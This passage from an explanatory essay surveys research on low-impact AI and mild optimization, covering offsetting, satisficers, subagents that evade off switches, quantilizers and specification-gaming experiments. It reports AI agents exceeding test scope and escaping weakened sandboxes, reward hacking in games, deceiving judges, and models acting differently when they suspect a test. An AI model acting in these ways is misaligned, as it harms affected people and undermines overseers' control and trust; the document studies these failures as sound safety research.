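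Commenters on the 2013 post imagined an extreme case of offsetting, in which an AI whose penalty depends only on the state of the world in fifty years could act without restraint for 49 years and spend the last one putting everything back. The reply was that the AI would have to recreate the missing art and people, and catch up with light that had already left the solar system. Hiding a ruined planet would therefore be very hard, though adjusting a death rate would be much easier.

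Some offsetting is desirable, as Victoria Krakovna, who led the work on relative reachability, explained in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. If an agent opens the front door on its way to the shop, it should close the door behind it so that burglars don't get in. The stepwise baseline discourages this, because once the door is open, the baseline becomes a future in which it stays open. A baseline in which the agent never acted avoids this problem but brings back the one with the rescued vase.

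Krakovna had come to prefer the baseline in which the agent never acts, and wanted the reward function to prevent the bad offsetting, for example by rewarding the agent for every moment the vase is intact. The host, Daniel Filan, replied that for something like a cancer cure, the reward would have to specify all the good things people might do with their longer lives. Krakovna agreed this was difficult and said she had no good answer.

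Exempting every consequence of the task's success would permit too much, as Arbital shows with the example of an AI that paints cars pink. People will notice that their cars are pink, and the AI should not prevent that. But if the paint consists of self-replicating pink nanomachines, their spread is also a consequence of painting the cars. People could tell the AI that they may be surprised but not eaten by the nanomachines, but then the AI would need to know which consequences are good, and low impact was meant to make that knowledge unnecessary.

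One way to avoid judging consequences as good or bad is to exempt only the typical ones. Most ways of painting a car pink lead the owner to notice, and very few lead to nanomachines that consume bystanders. But a typical result may not be good enough. People who ask an AI to shut down a nuclear power plant want it to err on the side of preventing a release of radioactivity, even if a typical shutdown would cause one.

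MIRI's agenda suggests using the causal structure of the AI's model of the world. It draws on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account of counterfactuals, a formal method for working out what would change if one fact were different. Follow-on effects are those caused by achieving the goal, so the AI would work out what changes because the house exists. The family's new address is a follow-on effect, but the damage next door is not, because it comes from how the AI got its timber. The AI would then look for a plan that has the follow-on effects of success and few other effects.

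Whether the nanomachines' spread counts as a side effect depends on how the AI describes the goal. If the goal is for the cars to be pink, the spread counts, because it does not follow from the colour. But if the goal is for the cars to have this particular coating, the spread follows from the coating and is exempt.

Even a perfect causal model would not separate wanted effects from unwanted ones. If the house is unsound and later collapses, that is a follow-on effect nobody wanted. Spending money on materials is acceptable, even though it is not a follow-on effect. The agenda therefore proposes that the AI also ask its operators about possible effects. Arbital similarly suggests that an impact measure could list a plan's effects in order of size, so that the operators could approve the few large ones they wanted. The measure would then only have to find the large effects. But an AI that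 gets a lower penalty whenever its operators approve an effect has an incentive to influence what they approve.

### Learning what people would reject

Paul Christiano thought that an AI could learn what to avoid without a separate definition of impact. In a discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky under Arbital's page on low impact, he described an agent that leaves something alone if it predicts that a person would call the change problematic. If "important change" depends too much on human values for the agent to learn, but it can learn "big change", it can still use size as evidence of importance. For example, if 1% of big changes are important, a reasonable learner should predict at least as well as one that gives every big change a 1% chance of being important. Christiano concluded that the agent could behave at least as well as one that first learned an impact measure and then used it to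 avoid or flag big changes. If the agent was bad at predicting people's answers, it would be uncertain about many changes and could be cautious about all of them.

Yudkowsky replied that people can check only a limited number of items. Ten checkers who each do four detailed checks and forty quick ones can cover 440 items a day. If the AI ranks a catastrophic action as the thousandth most worrying item on its list, nobody will look at it. Christiano's 1% argument does not rule this out, because an agent can predict well on average and still badly underestimate the one change that matters.

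In a related exchange under Arbital's list of open problems, about an AI that makes burritos, Christiano suggested giving the judge more resources. If the judge evaluates only 1% of the AI's decisions, it can use fifty times as much computation on each one as the AI did. It could also assess a plan's steps before the AI carries them out, and examine the computation that produced them. He admitted that the AI might still think of a deception that did not occur to the judge, and considered this the biggest open problem for his approach.

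Yudkowsky's deeper worry was that people would not understand what the AI had learned. He compared a learned concept of impact to a neural network that the right pattern of static can fool. The concept might work until the AI gained new options, and then fail on a plan nobody had considered. The AI's planning would make this more likely, because it would search for plans that the learned concept wrongly classed as harmless. If low impact has an understandable core, people could check whether the AI had learned it and have more confidence in the next expansion of its options. Christiano recognised part of this danger. He was most concerned about the change from a weak agent with dumb plans to a smarter one whose plans might be optimised to look low impact. But he doubted that low impact would ever have a clean theoretical definition.

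Krakovna's view in 2021 was closer to Christiano's on that point. She told AXRP that a useful impact measure independent of human values is probably impossible, and credited the argument to the researcher Rohin Shah. She cited Armstrong's example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. If the water is ordinary, nobody minds, but if it is special in some way, the spill matters, and the robot has to know something about people's preferences to tell the difference. Krakovna still thought it might be worth keeping impact as a separate part of the objective, even if the AI learned it from people, because people might find a separate term easier to interpret. That would partly address Yudkowsky's concern.

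### How well trained agents stay within a task

Recent tests of AI agents measure how much restraint the agents have learned without an explicit impact measure like R. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute asked the company's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations.

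Anthropic then built a test for this kind of behaviour. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, describe giving models routine tasks in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. They deliberately weakened the sandbox and left something outside it that would help with the task. The instructions sometimes stressed urgency but never gave permission to leave.

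杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* that Mythos 5 used outside resources without reasonable authorisation in 25.8% of tests. Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models did so in 0.6% to 1.6% of tests, although they still reached outside or tried to in 21% to 32%. Attempts to reach outside fell by 68% to 96% when the instructions described the sandbox and its limits and told the model to stop and report when it lacked permission.

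These results support Christiano's expectation that agents can learn a good deal of restraint. But Anthropic has not fully established why the newer models do better, which is the kind of ignorance that worried Yudkowsky. The models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found, in a separate set of audits, that in 43% of transcripts Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse.

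## Mild optimization: getting an AI to stop at good enough

An AI that maximises U = u − μR works as hard at lowering its penalty as at its task. If the measure R has a flaw, a powerful search for low values of R will probably find it. Arbital's *Mild optimization* therefore pairs low impact with the problem of getting an AI to pursue a goal well enough and then stop. Asked to paint one car pink with little impact, such an AI would paint the car, get its impact fairly low, and not pursue tiny further improvements in either score.

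MIRI wanted a perfect measure of impact, which would be safe however hard an AI searched. But it also followed the computer security practice of making each part of a system safe on its own and then assuming that it might fail anyway. If the impact measure R is flawed, an AI that searches less hard is less likely to exploit the flaw.

Taylor and colleagues give two examples of an AI putting too much effort into a goal. An AI told to make only 1,000 paperclips makes them, then uses every resource it has to check that there are 1,000 and that its sensors work. An AI with an impact penalty devotes everything to keeping that penalty low, discreetly preventing bystanders from noticing it as it does its daily tasks.

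Most AI systems in 2016 were mild only because they weren't capable of optimizing harder. Game developers sometimes made them mild on purpose, for example by limiting how many moves ahead a chess program searched so that people could enjoy playing against it. This works because the program can't increase its own search depth.

### Capped goals and satisficers

Capping the goal is not enough because more control still makes success more certain, as in Armstrong's paperclip example. If u is 1 when at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, the AI will prefer a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success to one with a 0.999 chance. If using a little more energy always allows a slightly better plan, the AI will use all the energy it can reach.

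Bostrom suggested a satisficer instead, an agent that accepts any option whose expected score passes a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, the AI may settle for an ordinary plan with a paintbrush, but a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success also passes. Taylor and colleagues imagine telling an AI to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% probability. The first plan it considers might be to make as many as physically possible, which is also acceptable. Satisficing works if the AI comes across easy plans before extreme ones, but the rule doesn't ensure that it will, a flaw Bostrom acknowledged.

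### How a satisficer becomes a maximiser

Armstrong had raised another problem in October 2011, arguing in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that a satisficer able to rewrite itself might not remain one. A satisficer sometimes takes an option with a lower expected u than a maximiser would. So unless others punish maximisers, expected u is at least as high with a maximiser in charge. If a complicated plan would meet the satisficer's target, the satisficer could also meet it by turning itself into a maximiser, which would then handle the planning. This may be simpler for an agent that can easily edit itself.

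A commenter asked why a satisficer that already expected to meet its target would turn itself into a maximiser. Armstrong replied that changing would meet the target too. Another commenter, BruceyB, gave a case where changing is the only way to meet it. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down she gets ten. She would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. A maximiser would hold out for ten and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so Sally rewrites herself as a maximiser before the toss.

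Other commenters thought she could avoid this by choosing a whole strategy in advance, including refusing the nine. Armstrong took that as support for his view, because a satisficer that did this would already behave like a maximiser in many situations. One critic argued that the problem came from keeping the threshold outside the utility function, and that if utility stopped rising at nine, the agent would not care whether it was a maximiser. Armstrong answered that such an agent already is a maximiser, with a bounded utility function, and the two agreed that their dispute was about words.

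The post's title overstates its argument. Outside cases like Sally's, a satisficer is indifferent between becoming a maximiser and remaining a satisficer, so people still can't rely on it to stay mild.

Arbital describes this as a failure of reflective stability. A reflectively stable agent would not choose to replace its way of deciding or build a successor that decides differently, but a satisficer may be as willing to build a maximiser as another satisficer. A satisficer is still reflectively consistent, meaning that it approves of its own way of deciding, because it is willing to build another satisficer.

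The agent doesn't have to rewrite itself for this to happen. In *The subagent problem is really hard* (September 2015), Armstrong considers an AI that must achieve X within a fixed number of computer cycles. It can use some of those cycles to create a second AI with the same goal and no limit. Limits on energy fail in the same way, and so does an off switch, because people can turn off the first AI while the second carries on. Arbital argues that a sufficiently clever and lazy person would also build an AI to do the work at some stage, since that takes less effort.

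Banning subagents would require defining them. Armstrong asked whether a corporation counts as one, or an employee, or a pile of rocks with water running through it, which might be art or a slow computer. In *Tackling the subagent problem* (January 2016), he added that an AI could get around any imperfect definition by creating a subagent not covered by it.

Armstrong had been more hopeful in March 2015. *Detecting agents and subagents* proposes looking for powerful agents by their importance to predicting the future. Given a snapshot of the world taken just after a superintelligent AI was turned on, the AI would be the most useful thing to know about. If its importance later dropped suddenly and something else's rose, the AI might have built a successor. A good satisficer should never register as a powerful agent on this test, and Armstrong thought this could even define a satisficer.

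This reverses Armstrong's low-impact idea, and in September he still thought that low-impact methods could keep subagents from having much influence without having to identify them. But MIRI wanted mild optimization partly as protection against flaws in the impact measure, and it can't provide that protection if the AI stays mild only because the measure works. Arbital therefore requires that the AI neither seek out every loophole in a definition of low impact nor approve of building subagents that optimise harder.

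### Taylor's quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at MIRI and the first author of its 2016 agenda, proposed an agent that might have both. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents the quantilizer as an alternative to maximisers, such as one that is told to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer chooses an action in four steps:

1. It starts from a base distribution γ, which gives every available action a probability. For example, γ(a) could be the probability that a person would take action a.
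2. It ranks the actions by expected utility.
3. It keeps the best-ranked actions that together have a fraction q of the base probability.
4. It draws one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

If q = 1, the agent samples its actions from the base distribution. As q approaches zero, the agent behaves more like a maximiser restricted to actions that have nonzero probability under the base distribution.

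The kept actions have total probability q under γ, so the quantilizer divides each of their probabilities by q to make them add up to one. Every other action gets probability zero. (An action on the boundary may be partly kept.) If Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of taking action a, then Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action.

Now let c(a) be the harm done by action a that the utility function leaves out. The designers don't need to know what c is, as long as it is never negative. The quantilizer's expected cost is

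E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ γ(a)c(a)/q = E_γ[c]/q

so it is at most 1/q times the expected cost of the base distribution. Suppose a catastrophe costs 1, everything else costs nothing, and a person acting normally has a one-in-a-million chance of causing the catastrophe. The base cost is then 10⁻⁶. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 100 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁴, or one chance in ten thousand.

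This bound gets much weaker if the agent chooses separately at each of several steps. Suppose the catastrophe requires three particular actions in a row, and a person takes each of them one time in a hundred, so the probability that a person causes the catastrophe is again 10⁻⁶. If each of the three is the highest-ranked action at its step, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes all three with certainty. Each choice can make an action 100 times more likely, so three choices can make a sequence 100³ = 1,000,000 times more likely. The bound on the probability of catastrophe becomes 10⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 1, which provides no protection.

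If each step instead carried its own separate risk of 10⁻⁶, the total would be at most 3 × 10⁻⁴, so the problem comes from harms that build up over a combination of steps. The agent could restore the bound of 10⁻⁴ by drawing one complete three-step plan from the top 1% of plans, but it would gain less because it would select only once instead of three times. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

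The cap on each action can also help with reflective stability. Building a maximiser may be an excellent way to satisfice, but if that action is almost absent from the base distribution, a quantilizer will rarely take it either. Arbital treated this as the most important feature. However, it depends on whose actions make up the base distribution. A commenter on Armstrong's 2015 subagent post remarked that people also try to create subagents when they try to build an AI. A quantilizer modelled on AI researchers might therefore build subagents quite often.

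### A base distribution that is safe and capable

Taylor justifies having the agent draw at random from good actions, instead of taking the one it ranks highest, by assuming an adversary. The designers know only that the base distribution has a low expected cost, and the adversary may assign costs to actions in any way consistent with that. It does the most harm by putting all the cost on the action whose probability the agent has raised by the largest factor. If the agent always takes one action that the base distribution takes one time in a billion, the adversary can give that action a cost of 1,000 and the base distribution's expected cost will be only 10⁻⁶.

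The agent's best defence is never to raise any action's probability by more than a fixed factor. A quantilizer gets the highest expected utility possible within that limit by raising the probabilities of the best-ranked actions by the full factor and setting the rest to zero.

Ryan Carey examined the assumption that hidden costs are never negative in a 2019 post, *When to use quantilization*. If actions can have unlimited hidden benefits as well as harms, these might cancel out in the base distribution, but a quantilizer might keep the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones. In that case, only exact imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee. Carey thought this was the better model for a fully general, autonomous AI, because its actions could have complex effects far into the future. The original assumption might still suit some narrower tasks.

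Even where the assumption holds, someone has to supply the base distribution. Taylor and colleagues call this the main problem, because a random action from the distribution must be safe, while a random action from its top 1% must be likely to solve the task. Suppose people trying to cure a cancer would find a cure one time in a million. A quantilizer would then need a q of about one in a million to find the cure reliably, and the bound would allow a million times the base risk. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* similarly concludes that when the base is a generative model, such as a language model, quantilizing makes the model more dangerous to the extent that it makes it more powerful. Quantilizing also takes a lot of computation, since an agent that finds top-1% actions by sampling needs about a hundred samples for each action it takes.

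### Limiting optimization in trained models

The 2016 agenda proposed several lines of research. One was to penalise an AI for showing more intelligence than its task needs, while still getting it to finish quickly and without waste. But nobody knew how to measure optimization well enough to penalise it. Another was to build Atari-style games with glitches that a clever player could exploit, then look for methods that score well without exploiting the glitches. The agenda also suggested that if researchers could stop an AI from modifying itself or outsourcing its computation, they might be able to reduce its abilities until its results were only good enough.

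Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, ran tests much like the second proposal. In one game, an agent rewarded for moving a car to the right parked it on the right-hand hill and never drove to the finish. In another, an agent rewarded for leaning forward fell over instead of hopping. In Video Pinball, an agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely and add to the score. Carey's quantilizers learned from the best-scoring fraction of recorded human games.

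The quantilizers scored higher on the designer's true measure than the agents trained to maximise the flawed reward in all three games. In the hopping game, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was also substantially better than plain imitation of the human players, but in the other two games quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation. The theory offered a guarantee only in Video Pinball. That guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, and Carey's had to approximate one from a limited number of recordings.

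Developers of language models already use a similar-looking method. When they train a model on human feedback, they often penalize it for moving away from the starting model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A commenter on *Explained simply*, a summary of the quantilizer paper, pointed out the resemblance but argued that the important part of Taylor's work was the proof that quantilizing is the best policy when the designers know almost nothing about the costs.

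The penalty depends on the divergence, which averages log probability ratios over all the answers, whereas a quantilizer caps how much each answer's probability can increase. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6, from its base distribution. A penalized model with the same divergence could give a 38% probability to an answer that the starting model gives one time in a million, if the reward for that answer were high enough. The quantilizer could give that answer a probability of at most 0.01%. If the answer is the catastrophe in the earlier example, the expected cost is 0.38 with the penalty and at most 0.0001 with the quantilizer.

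Carey shows that an agent can do even worse if it picks the single action with the best weighted sum of reward and closeness to human behaviour, because there is no limit to how harmful the adversary can make that one action. This result does not quite apply to a language model that samples its answers. But both the penalty and the quantilizer rely on the starting distribution being safe, and developers do not usually choose a starting model for its safety.

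In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) make a broader case that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once someone optimizes hard for the measure. They argue that training never produces a model that fully satisfies its objective, because the model's capacity, the data and the computing time are all finite, and that the objective never fully captures what the developers want. With enough optimization, these gaps can make the true result worse as the measured score improves. Developers cannot find the turning point in advance, the same difficulty Armstrong and Levinstein's operators had in setting μ.

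Taylor and colleagues counted early stopping, which ends training before a model fits its data too closely, as a makeshift form of mild optimization. Early stopping limits only how hard developers train the model, which could still search for extreme plans when someone gives it a goal. A quantilizer would limit the search itself, but nobody has a standard way to train one. LessWrong's page on *Quantilization*, last edited in December 2024, describes it as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. An advocate of risk-averse AI, writing in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, called training a quantilizer an open problem.

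The risk-averse alternative gives an AI diminishing returns, so a sure, modest gain can outweigh a gamble on a huge one. This could make a risky attempt to seize power less attractive. But the AI still maximises expected utility, so it would still prefer a 0.9999 chance of a pink car to a 0.999 chance. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* goes further than either proposal and looks for agents that have no utility function.
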